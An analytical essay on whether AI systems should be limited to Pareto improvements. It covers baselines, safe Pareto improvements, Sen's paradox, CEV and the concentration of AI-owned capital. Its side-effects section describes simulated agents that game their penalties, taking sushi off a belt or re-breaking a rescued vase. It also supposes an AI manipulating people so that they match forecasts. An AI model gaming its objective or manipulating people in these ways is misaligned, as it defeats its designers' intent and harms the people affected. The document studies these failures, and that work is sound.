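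Ammann keeps parts of the original idea. She still wants research on "quantitative bargaining solutions" for combining different stakeholders' preferences, and she gives an example of a safety specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

Such a limit resembles a Pareto test only if it applies to each person separately. Suppose Ann's and Ben's districts each face a 2% risk of a blackout when the AI does nothing. A plan that cuts Ann's risk to 0.5% and raises Ben's to 3% lowers the average risk to 1.75% but leaves Ben worse off.

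Few other researchers work on this part of Dalrymple's list. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counted four research agendas that address it, compared with 29 on AI systems whose goals go wrong in new situations. The review describes the problem partly as preventing inappropriate concentrations of power. A Pareto test alone does not prevent them, since (110, 10) passes it.

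### Which world counts as the baseline?

Anyone who limits an AI to Pareto improvements has to choose a baseline. It can be how well off people are today, as if the world could stay as it is, or how well off they would be at the same later date without the AI. Dalrymple's phrase "no superintelligence" describes the second baseline.

Suppose that, without an AI's involvement, Ann's investments will rise over the next year while a new motorway takes most of the trade from Ben's shop. The AI proposes a different route, which would save some of Ben's trade but reduce Ann's gain.

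| | Today | Next year without the AI | Next year with its plan | Compared with today | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 99 | 96 | Gains 6 | Loses 3 |
| Ben | 10 | 4 | 8 | Loses 2 | Gains 4 |

The plan leaves Ben worse off than the frozen baseline and Ann worse off than the counterfactual one, so a strict Pareto requirement would block it on either baseline. The counterfactual baseline protects Ann's future profits as well as her present wealth, and it lowers the minimum that the AI owes Ben because he is expected to lose.

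People can observe the frozen baseline. But people age, firms fail and harvests vary, so an AI that had to keep everyone at today's level would be responsible for every misfortune. Under the counterfactual baseline, the AI is responsible only for what it changes. However, nobody ever sees the world without the AI, so somebody has to forecast it, and Ann has a reason to hire forecasters who expect her to do well in that world. If the forecasters had predicted 95 units for her instead of 99, the plan would have been a Pareto improvement.

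A grim forecast can also make the limit rule out almost nothing. If a war would otherwise reduce Ann and Ben to (5, 1), a plan that leads to (118, 2) is a Pareto improvement, even though Ben has 10 today. The people who build the AI might sincerely believe such a forecast, and the limit would then let them keep nearly everything.

### Baselines for robots that break vases

Researchers have faced the same choice in a simpler setting. A robot that has to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way because nobody told it not to. One remedy is to reduce its reward when it changes its surroundings, which requires a baseline to measure the change from. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

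- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent started. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer can eat, because he would have eaten anyway. In another simulation, the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. But in the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a change. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.
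- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. The rescue counts as a change only once, and the intact vase then becomes part of the baseline.

The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has not broken it yet, so Krakovna and colleagues also compare forecasts of what will happen if the agent does nothing from then on.

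An AI that had to keep Ann at 90 units could behave like the agent in the sushi restaurant. If a rival opened a better shop next to hers, the AI would have a reason to interfere, even though it had not caused her loss. A Pareto test with a counterfactual baseline avoids this problem. It also avoids the problem in the vase example, because it rules out only losses and so would not rule out a rescue.

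The stepwise baseline would work badly as a test of distribution because it ignores earlier holdings. If the AI wrongly moved units from Ben to Ann, the new holdings would become the baseline at the next step, and the AI would be penalised for returning the units. The Pareto requirement similarly protects a thief if it takes effect the day after the theft.

These penalties also allow some harms that a Pareto limit would forbid. Krakovna and colleagues wanted an agent to be able to break eggs to make an omelette, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. One of their measures averages the loss of future possibilities over all the states the world could be in, regardless of whose possibilities they are. An agent with such a penalty might harm Ben if the task were valuable enough.

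Later work has kept the stepwise baseline. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises an action only if its expected results are worse than those of doing nothing. Others have proposed baselines in which somebody acts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a suggestion by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy to compare an AI with one that always hands the decision to a human. That baseline would depend on how competent the human is and whose side the human is on.

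Dalrymple's 2023 list included a similar penalty for plans that move the world away from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. He saw that this could lead an AI to control people so that they behaved as forecast. He proposed keeping the AI so uncertain about human decisions that it could not even assign them probabilities. The best way to avoid disturbing people would then be to leave them alone. A commenter asked how this could work, since everything useful that an AI does has countless small effects on what people do next.

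### Safe Pareto improvements

Another line of research measures improvements against how a conflict would otherwise play out. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, worries that two of them could each commit to demanding 60% of something before noticing that the other had done the same. Its 2026 research agenda promotes safe Pareto improvements, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. These are changes to how parties bargain that make all of them better off whatever strategies they would have used. For example, two AI systems could bargain as before but agree to accept the result of a simulated war, instead of fighting a real one, if talks fail.

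*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Before they play, they agree to write their moves on paper and let what they write determine what they actually do and what they pay each other. With Ann and Ben as the drivers, the payoffs are as follows.

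| Moves | Original game (Ann, Ben) | Game on paper (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Ann dares, Ben swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Ann swerves, Ben dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5. The extra payoff comes from another option Ben has in the original game, conceding, which gives Ann 8 and him 0. He would never choose it because swerving always gives him more. But it has the highest total payoff, so if Ann dares and Ben swerves on paper, he can concede in reality and she can pay him 3. If both dare on paper, they draw lots between a real crash and both swerving, which gives each an average of −2.

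All the payoffs move towards 5 by the same proportion, so neither driver has a new reason to dare or to swerve. For instance, in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each dares one time in six in both games. So Ann and Ben do not have to agree about who would have won. If Ann would have dared and Ben would have swerved, she still gets 5 and he gets 3 instead of 1.

Safe Pareto improvements aim not to shift bargaining power at all. This avoids a difficulty with other proposals, which need the parties to agree on a fair division or on what would happen without a deal, but it also means that whoever would have won by intimidation still wins. Gauthier, by contrast, wanted to take away what people gain by harming others before bargaining begins. Safe Pareto improvements make conflict less destructive without making its outcome fairer, which is still a large benefit if the alternative is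 a war between AI systems.

Agreements that make conflict less harmful might encourage people to demand more, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that parties will join such an agreement only if joining does not lead the other side to raise its demands. It is still working out how to state this condition, and whether an AI's demands must also match what it would have asked for had it known in advance that the other side would refuse to join. It also worries that early AI systems will make hasty commitments that rule out these agreements later, and plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments.

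Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that these improvements exist more often when players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff, paying each other, or selling a contract to an outsider. In a version of Chicken where nobody can concede, every outcome is worth 6 in total except a crash, which is worth −18. Ann and Ben can sell a contract that commits them never to crash in reality. When both dare on paper, they take a safe outcome worth 6 and pay the outsider 24. This leaves them with −9 each, the same as a crash, so their incentives don't change. If each dares one time in six, they pay the outsider once in 36 games on average, so the contract is worth two thirds of a unit, which they receive in advance and share.

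To see how often safe improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments between the players made the improvements much more common, and larger. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other. Ann and Ben then have a new bargaining problem, with the original game as its disagreement point.

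### Simulating what people would agree to

Most decisions an AI makes are too small or too urgent for the people affected to negotiate. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI should estimate what those people would agree to. They define a contract as an agreement, reached without deception, manipulation or coercion, that leaves each person better off, in expectation, than their best alternative. One reason they give for this approach is that it avoids domination, in which one party imposes its view on the others. They suggest measuring mutual benefit by the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain over a "non-cooperative baseline".

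Working out an ideal agreement every time would take too much effort, so the AI would choose a method to suit the case. It could follow an existing rule in ordinary situations and simulate a negotiation when the situation is unusual or the stakes are high. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 pm, but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it. An AI that knew about their agreement and understood the ban's purpose could see that it should make an exception.

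Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases, such as whether an AI should open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, is out of reach. In half of them, following the usual rule would block an outcome that benefits everyone. Models told to apply rules often got these cases wrong. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right, but produced the most text. Models that chose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and length.

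The researchers used the contractualist ideal to write the correct answers, so the experiment shows that models can apply the method but not that the method is fair. The hard cases also start from existing rights. The AI asks whether a file's owner would consent to its being opened, and takes her ownership as given. This is a sensible starting point for small favours between colleagues, where asking who deserves to own every file would be absurd.

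The starting point matters more if an AI uses the same method to divide the gains from a new technology. Levine and colleagues rule out coercion in making the agreement, but do not say what to do if somebody's best alternative came from past coercion. If the baseline is what people now hold, Ann keeps whatever she stole from Ben.

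## Whether any AI policy could leave nobody worse off

Even if everyone agreed on a baseline, an AI would still have to decide what counts as a loss. Dalrymple wanted plans that improve things by each citizen's own standards, and some people's standards concern how others live or who governs them. The AI researcher Thomas Cederborg argues that if an AI counts all such preferences, no plan can leave everyone at least as well off. An earlier objection from Cederborg had led Dalrymple to limit the random dictator to Pareto improvements, but Cederborg thinks this limit leaves the dictator with no options.

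### Two people are enough

Cederborg imagines Gregg, who believes that any AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so. Gregg would rather have no such AI than one that spares heretics. Dave, whom Gregg considers a heretic, will not accept punishment. If the AI punishes Dave, Dave is worse off than he would be without it. If it spares him, Gregg is worse off. So nothing the AI does is a Pareto improvement on a world without it. Growth does not help, because Gregg's objection has nothing to do with how much he gets.

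Doing nothing also leaves someone worse off. If an AI could punish Dave but stays idle, it has still spared him, so Gregg is worse off as soon as somebody switches it on.

Cederborg points out that the parts of Gregg's view are fairly ordinary. Many people think that an armed police officer who ignores a shooting has done something terrible, that wicked people deserve punishment, and that it matters who holds power. Gregg is unusual because nothing would persuade him to make an exception. But under the Pareto requirement, a single veto is enough to block a policy. If one person in a hundred million thought like Gregg, a world of eight billion would contain about 80 such people.

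### Twenty cakes for ten people

Another forum user doubted that hostility rules out every deal and gave an example with nine heretics and one fanatic. Each has one cake, and a machine can make 20 more. The heretics care only about their own cakes and avoiding torture. The fanatic likes cake and likes to see heretics tortured, and each extra cake a heretic gets bothers him as much as losing one of his own.

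Suppose the fanatic gets 11 of the new cakes, each heretic gets one, and nobody is tortured. Each heretic is one cake better off. The fanatic gains 11 from his own cakes and loses 9 because the heretics get theirs, so he is 2 better off. The forum user admitted that this split is not especially fair. But if everyone got two cakes, the fanatic would gain 2 and lose 18, so he would veto the split.

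The more he hates the heretics, the more cake he must get. The table assumes that the machine makes all 20 cakes and that people can divide them.

| Fanatic's loss for each cake a heretic gets | Least he must get | Most that each heretic can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 18 | 0.2 |

Some Pareto improvement remains however strong his hatred is, because he could take all 20 cakes and leave the heretics as they were. Gregg is different because no number of cakes would compensate him for an AI that spares heretics.

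Mutual hostility can prevent growth from being a Pareto improvement even without anyone as rigid as Gregg. Suppose Ann and Ben each lose 2 units of satisfaction for every unit the other gains. No division of new units then leaves both of them at least as well off. But if each burned one of their own units, each would lose 1 from their own loss and gain 2 from the other's, so burning the units would be a Pareto improvement. Cederborg describes a more extreme pair, Gregg and a second fanatic, Jeff, who define heresy so differently that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Anything that improves anyone's life then upsets Gregg or Jeff.

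### Would Gregg change his mind?

Some proposals would have an AI act on what people would want after reflection rather than what they want now. The best known is AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), described in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Under CEV, a superintelligent AI would work out what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood themselves perfectly. It would act to the extent that most of them would want the same things.

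The forum user saw only about a 20% chance that Gregg's view would not survive this process. Others are more hopeful. One commenter guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture after reflection, because people who call for it are confused. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that the traits people call evil, such as those of a dictator or a scammer, do not make someone hopeless at reflection. But it compares the results with those of extrapolating a random non-human mammal, which is a low bar. A reader objected that plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake.

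Cederborg answers that Gregg sees sparing heretics as an outrage in itself, not because of a mistake of fact or a long argument that might contain an error. To remove his objection, reflection would have to rewrite his morality in a way he would find horrific, and do the same to everyone like him. Reflection would probably make such views rarer, but to meet the Pareto requirement they would have to disappear completely.

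The forum user also observed that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, so they must gain more from trade than they lose by seeing the other side prosper. Cederborg replies that ordinary economic life never tests Gregg's view. An economist who calls a new policy a Pareto improvement does not ask whether it upsets people who want heretics to burn in hell. Everyone ignores that objection, and those who hold it cannot veto the policy. Trade shows that many fanatics would accept a deal, but not that all would.

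The forum user eventually agreed that the argument works if the baseline is a world without superintelligence, and suggested a new baseline in which the AI exists but does nothing. Gregg could then no longer object to the AI's existence. Cederborg responded with a slightly different fanatic, who thinks an AI that never acts is not in charge of anything, and so objects only when it starts to act. The forum user found this person less convincing and thought the new baseline was an improvement, though not a solution.

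### The price of hostility

Dalrymple asked only for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, so he could ignore Gregg and negotiate with everyone open to a deal. Cederborg thinks this would give a lot of influence to people who are almost as hostile as Gregg but are barely willing to accept a bribe.

He first noticed the problem in a version of CEV in which delegates bargain on everyone's behalf, with an unrestricted random dictator as the disagreement point. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and illustrated it with a calculation. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else if they had the power, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For an ordinary person, a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The other 99% would therefore give up the entire future to avoid the lottery.

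How much the cruel 1% can demand depends on how bad hell is. If hell is 10 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth 0.89, and they can demand about 11% of the future. If it is only as bad as heaven is good, they can demand about 2%. One commenter thought that minds designed for happiness might suffer less intensely than humans do, which would reduce this share. Cederborg replied to a similar objection, in the discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, that a very clever AI could always come up with something worse than people expect.

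Dalrymple's limit on the dictator removes this threat. But as the cakes show, people can still demand payment for tolerating someone else's good fortune.

This can also protect whoever starts ahead. Suppose Ann, who has 90 units to Ben's 10, minds each unit Ben gains as much as losing one of her own. She must then gain at least as many units as he does, so the gap of 80 can never shrink, however large the total becomes. If she minded half as much, equal shares would be possible once the total reached 340, compared with 180 if she did not mind at all. If Ben instead minds Ann's gains unit for unit, the gap cannot widen, and if they both mind this much, it stays at 80.

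### Counting only preferences about one's own life

The obvious remedy is to ignore objections that come from hostility. The forum user suggested that nobody should be able to reject a plan because it makes Dave happier, but they could still reject it because the sound of Dave cracking his knuckles annoys them.

Cederborg answered that people can make incompatible demands without hostility. Suppose the ancient Egyptians built a temple, took it down, and used its stones to build another, which has since collapsed. Intef thinks that anyone with enough power has a duty to rebuild the first temple, and Ahmose thinks the same about the second. Neither wishes anybody harm, and most people would be happy with either temple. But if each man would rather have no AI than one that builds the other temple or neither, there is again no Pareto improvement.

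A stricter rule would count only preferences about a person's own life. This would exclude Gregg, Intef and Ahmose, but also a parent's wish that a child be safe. Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that respecting people's choices about their own lives can conflict with what everyone wants. He began from the idea that some matters are nobody else's business. For example, he thought a society should let you sleep on your back or your belly even if most people care which.

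His best-known example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more, as Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains.

| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |
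| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd |

If each decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not. But as Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) points out, both would prefer that Prude read it instead. Combining their rights with the Pareto principle produces a circle, in which Lewd reading beats nobody reading because that is Lewd's choice, nobody reading beats Prude reading because that is Prude's choice, and Prude reading beats Lewd reading because both prefer it. Sen proved that no rule can work for every set of preferences, obey the Pareto principle, and give at least two people the final say over even one personal matter each.

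An AI that counted only preferences about a person's own life would avoid the circle by ignoring the last comparison. It would give the book to Lewd and treat Prude as unaffected. If both then asked it to give the book to Prude instead, it would refuse, because it would count the change as a loss for each of them. Lewd would have less to read, and Prude would have to read something he dislikes.

One can reply that this agreement deserves little respect. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objected that the Pareto principle applies even when people agree for different reasons. Lewd and Prude agree on the outcome for opposite reasons, since Lewd wants to corrupt Prude, while Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands. But the rule would also override people who agree for the same reason. If Ann and Ben would each give up a unit to save a forest that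 neither will visit, the AI would count two losses and no gains.

Another reply is that Lewd and Prude could make a contract. The AI would then have to let people trade away control of their own lives, and somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (Erasmo) traces two rounds of debate over Sen's result, the second involving Buchanan. Defining freedom differently does not remove the conflict either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List, 2004) finds a version of it in the republican account of freedom, which holds that people are free if nobody has arbitrary power over them.

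The rule also affects the distribution of wealth. Under it, Ann cannot demand payment for Ben's progress, but Ben's objection to a widening gap does not count either. Adopting the rule means deciding that unfairness does not make a person worse off.

### A say over preferences about yourself

Cederborg prefers a different remedy, in which an AI would count a preference about Dave only if the preference showed concern for his well-being or Dave would approve of the AI's counting it. Suppose Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everybody else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. An AI that does what the group wants would change him, but one that followed Cederborg's rule would not. Dave could also exclude Gregg's wish to see him punished.

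Cederborg accepts that Gregg would find this abhorrent, and thinks that any AI safe for Dave has to disappoint Gregg. So in his remedy, Cederborg gives up the promise to leave nobody worse off by their own standards.

He admits that the rule is underspecified and not enough to make an AI safe. Prude may sincerely believe that he protects Lewd by keeping the book from him, and Gregg may believe that punishment will save Dave's soul. Much depends on whether these beliefs count as concern for the other person's well-being, which someone has to decide. The rule also doesn't resolve the demands about the temples, since neither is about a person.

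Ownership makes it harder to decide which preferences to exclude. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a fixed total of 100 units. Ben's wish that Ann should have 60 units instead of 90 is a preference about Ann, so it might be excluded. His wish to have 40 units himself is a preference about Ben, so it counts. But because the total is fixed, these are the same wish. Whether the AI should count it depends on whether Ann's wealth is part of her life, in the way that Dave's knuckles are part of his. Disagreements about redistribution are largely about this question.

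### Overruling a few objectors

An AI could instead accept any plan that nearly everyone supports. Wicksell wanted near-unanimity for taxes, Buchanan would have overridden unreasonable holdouts, and CEV requires agreement only among most people. The simplest version is a threshold. If a plan needs the support of 99.9% of people, neither Gregg nor Intef can block it alone.

However, 0.1% of eight billion is eight million people, and a threshold treats them all alike. Gregg objects to the AI sparing Dave, and Dave objects to being punished. Each is one objector among billions, so a rule that overrides Gregg because he is only one person can override Dave for the same reason.

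Cederborg uses simple majority rule to show the danger. If 51% of people mildly wanted the other 49% to suffer, they would probably do nothing about it in ordinary politics, because persecuting half the population could start a civil war. A powerful AI could persecute the minority at no risk to the majority, so even a mild preference might be enough. A higher threshold makes the unprotected group smaller, but a majority large enough to meet it can still agree to harm that group.

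The AI's designers would have to judge that punishment is a real loss and that living among unpunished heretics is not, in order to protect Dave and not Gregg. Most people would agree with that judgment. One commenter suggested leaving fanatics out, but warned that exclusions make it harder for people to agree on an AI's goals, and that people might go to war over them.

### Who counts?

It can be easier to find a Pareto improvement if the AI counts fewer people, but those it leaves out have no protection. In an example adapted from Cederborg, the AI counts only Gregg and an altruist who wants to maximise average welfare. Ten other people each have a welfare of 5, and Gregg thinks half of them are heretics. A plan that raises the five believers to 20 and lowers the five heretics to 0 doubles the average to 10. Gregg and the altruist both approve, so the plan is a Pareto improvement for the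 people the AI counts.

CEV counts only humans who exist now. People born later have no position in the baseline, and counting them would not fix this, because large changes affect who is born. Suppose that without an AI, Ann and Ben would stay at (90, 10) and their grandchildren would have 50 units each. The AI offers a plan that takes Ann and Ben to (150, 60) but leaves their grandchildren with 5 units each. The plan changes when people meet and have children, so these grandchildren would be different people, who would not have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the plan made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. An AI could compare generations instead of individuals and reject the plan because the grandchildren's generation would be poorer, but it would then be rejecting a plan that leaves no particular person worse off.

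Animals have a position in the baseline but cannot say what they would accept. If only humans count, a caged hen is protected only as far as humans want it to be, and a rule that counts only people's preferences about their own lives would remove even that protection. If the hen counts too, the Pareto requirement guarantees only that its life gets no worse than it is in the cage, and a farmer who would lose money by freeing it can veto its release.

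AI systems may also have interests. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that if some of them matter morally, giving them the values we want might violate their rights, such as a right to some say over their own values. A superintelligent AI would not exist in a baseline without superintelligence, so, as with the grandchildren, it is unclear that any treatment would leave it worse off than that baseline. But if AI systems had vetoes, people could gain influence by building more of them with suitable preferences. Ann, with 90 units, could afford nine times as many as Ben.

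## Whether abundance makes the starting distribution unimportant

Equal shares become a Pareto improvement on (90, 10) only when the total reaches 180, which would take decades of ordinary growth. If AI multiplied the total a thousandfold, to 100,000, Ann could keep her 90 units under almost any division. Some people conclude that Ann and Ben would then have little reason to care who started ahead.

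### Drexler's case for settling for half

In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler called outcomes in which everyone gains a great deal "Paretotopia". He argued that countries and companies that expect enormous growth have little reason to fight over it, because a reasonable share would already make them far richer and they could lose that gain by fighting. Drexler (2024) restated the argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, comparing growth of 50% with growth by a factor of 1,000.

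Suppose two parties each hold half of everything, and each party's welfare is the natural logarithm of what it holds. After the total grows, one party can accept half of the new total or try to seize 90% of it. If the attempt fails, that party is left with what it had at the start. The table shows how much welfare each outcome adds for that party.

| | Total grows by 50% | Total grows 1,000-fold |
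|---|---|---|
| Gain from taking half | 0.41 | 6.9 |
| Gain from taking 90% | 0.99 | 7.5 |
| Change for the party left with 10% | −1.20 | 5.3 |
| Highest risk of failure worth taking | 59% | 8% |

Taking 90% instead of half adds 0.59 in both columns, because it always means having 1.8 times as much. Drexler concedes in a footnote that a logarithmic model values equal ratios equally, however rich people are. Growth does change how much a party risks by trying to take more. He also thinks the model understates his case, since someone living on $100,000 a year would probably care much more about doubling that to $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

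The result depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. A party that values every unit equally, perhaps because it wants to spread its religion as widely as possible, would accept a 44% risk of failure even after thousandfold growth. People whose ambitions are hardest to satisfy may also be the most likely to seek control of a whole economy.

Drexler also says the parties must face a single decision about the whole expansion. Seventeen rounds of 50% growth amount to an almost thousandfold increase. If the parties renegotiated after each round, someone who looked only one round ahead would face the temptations in the middle column every time.

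The argument also requires that the weaker party be able to make the attempt fail. Ann starts with 90 units. If failure would return her to 90, she would accept up to about a 10% risk of it to take all the growth rather than settle for half. If Ben can create a larger risk, she should offer him half. Even if he can create only a one in 700 chance of failure, she does no worse by giving him 1,000 units, a hundred times what he has now. But if he can't threaten her at all, self-interest gives her no reason to share anything.

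### A hundred thousand units

Allowing only Pareto improvements would not settle what Ben gets either. Starting from (90, 10), moving to (50,000, 50,000) or to (99,990, 10) would leave nobody worse off. The restriction therefore permits equality but does not require it, and what Ben gets depends on the rule for choosing among the permitted outcomes.

| Rule | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50,000 | 50,000 |
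| Equal shares of the growth | 50,040 | 49,960 |
| Nash bargaining with logarithmic welfare | 56,500 | 43,500 |
| Shares in proportion to starting wealth | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| All growth to Ann | 99,990 | 10 |

Under the second rule, the gap is still 80 units, which hardly matters when each person has about 50,000. Nash bargaining preserves more of Ann's advantage, because Ben would have much less than Ann to live on if the talks failed. Under the fourth rule, Ann still has nine times as much as Ben, no matter how large the total becomes.

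Drexler described a version of that fourth outcome in his talk. He said that AI could end poverty while preserving relative wealth, so that billionaires would stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. Ben might reasonably welcome 10,000 units. But anyone who offers him this as the natural result of growth has chosen a rule that favours Ann, when several other rules would also make both of them vastly richer.

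### Does the limit lock in the status quo?

The 2019 forum post *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* proposed that an AI trying to learn a person's values should, by default, avoid creating situations in which moral ideas that usually go together no longer do, such as a race of willing slaves. The post called this a justified bias towards the status quo. A commenter asked whether this bias, taken to an extreme, would mean "locking in the status-quo as a base" for Pareto improvements and giving up larger overall gains. The commenter noted that Drexler's argument explicitly allows for this, and wondered whether it was ideal or only a necessary compromise.

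The author replied that the proposal would lock in only present values. Once an AI knew those values, it could make changes that left some people worse off if the overall gain was large enough. The distinction between values and holdings is useful because Ann and Ben's present values might favour equal shares even though their present holdings are unequal. The author said the proposal did not try to answer whose values should count.

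Very large growth weakens the commenter's worry about holdings if the Pareto limit is measured from today. The limit then reserves 90 units for Ann and 10 for Ben, and leaves 99.9% of the 100,000 units open to any division. It rules out much more if the baseline grows too. Suppose automation would take them to (90,000, 10,000) under existing property law, and the limit is measured from there. A tax that equalised their shares would leave Ann 40,000 units below that baseline, so the limit would forbid it. How much redistribution the limit allows would then depend on who would own the machines if the law didn't change.

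### Who would own the machines?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that without strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to whoever is richest when AI replaces human labour, or to their heirs. Within that group, the people who saved most and invested best for the long run would own a growing share.

They reason that tools and workers depend on each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when rich people accumulate more capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. This has limited the inequality that capital accumulation causes. If robots can use the hammers too, extra capital stays productive, and the share of income that goes to its owners rises towards 100%, compared with a historical 20% to 40% in developed countries.

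Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year, Ann owns 90% of the capital and Ben owns 10%, and they earn equal wages. If a third of income goes to capital, Ann receives about 63 units and Ben about 37. If output then rises to 100,000 and all of it goes to capital, Ann receives 90,000 and Ben 10,000. Ben's income has grown about 270-fold, while his share of total income has fallen from about 37% to 10%.

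About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Suppose Ben were one of them and lived on his wage of 33 units. If all workers together received 0.1% of the new output, his half of that share would be 50 units, and he would still gain. If they received 0.01%, he would get 5 units. Growth without transfers would then leave him worse off than today, so it would not be a Pareto improvement.

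American wealth has a Gini coefficient of 0.75, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything. The coefficient for income before redistribution is 0.42. Trammell and Patel put the figure for shares in public companies at well over 0.9. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would probably gain little value from automation.

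Astral Codex Ten summarises another essay's argument that the distribution of wealth would stay fixed, because everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, since rich people save more and can buy into fast-growing private companies. Even small differences in growth rates would greatly change people's shares of wealth over time. If Ann started with 90% of the pair's combined wealth and Ben with 10%, and hers grew by 30% a year and his by 25%, then after about 26 years she would be a thousand times richer and he would be some 350 times richer, but his share would have fallen to under 4%.

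In his reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but considers 100% an extreme case. Workers' share falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. Capital may stop growing once the return no longer covers the cost of replacing obsolete machines, and rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner. He suggests that capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%. Starting wealth would then matter less, but it would still matter, since a 70% capital share in the example above would give Ann 78% of income and Ben 22%.

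The disagreement matters more for taxes. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive global tax on capital. Albrecht warns that while labour still matters, such a tax would hurt workers, because people would build fewer of the machines that make labour productive. Trammell and Patel admit that their tax would slow growth, and that owners could avoid it by investing elsewhere. At a 5% return, an investor with capital in two countries who put all new investment in the one with the lower tax would need around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the other. At a 100% return, one year would be enough.

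Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare proposals such as taxes on robots, land and energy. In their model, physical capital such as computers and robots eventually receives nearly all income. They conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are those that spread the income from capital, by giving everyone a stake in the capital or by paying everyone a basic income out of capital taxes. A country whose machines are foreign-owned would have less to tax. They note that it makes no difference to inequality within that country whether the gains go to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems.

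A 20% tax on Ann's income of 90,000 and Ben's income of 10,000, with the revenue shared equally, would leave Ann with 82,000 and Ben with 18,000. Both would still have hundreds of times more than they have today. The tax would make Ann worse off only compared with a future without it.

### What growth does not dilute

Perhaps Ben should not mind how much Ann has. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, asks whether it matters who owns the robots if the robots meet every material need. It predicts that people will keep paying for work because a human did it, and that ideas about property will change considerably with such abundance. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth while others owned galaxies, as long as politics stayed stable.

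This is persuasive for food, medicine and most other things that machines can produce, but it does not apply to things whose supply stays fixed. As with the bicycle, the most that Ann and Ben would pay is proportional to their money. If they had 90,000 and 10,000 and were bidding for the only house on a beach, Ann would offer up to about 8,560 and Ben up to about 950, so Ann would still get the house even though everyone is richer.

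The dispute over Ann's workshop would not change either. Ben would now pay up to 8,650 units for a quiet night, but if Ann held the right, she would want 58,400 to give it up. A more equal division of the growth would make a sale possible. At the Nash outcome of (56,500, 43,500), Ben could just afford to buy the right, offering about 37,600 when Ann would accept about 36,700.

Land could become a more serious problem than beach houses. Owners of natural resources now receive only about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel think this share may stay low for a long time, but they expect it to approach 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Someone whose income had grown only tenfold could then be priced out of land and energy by owners whose income had grown a thousandfold.

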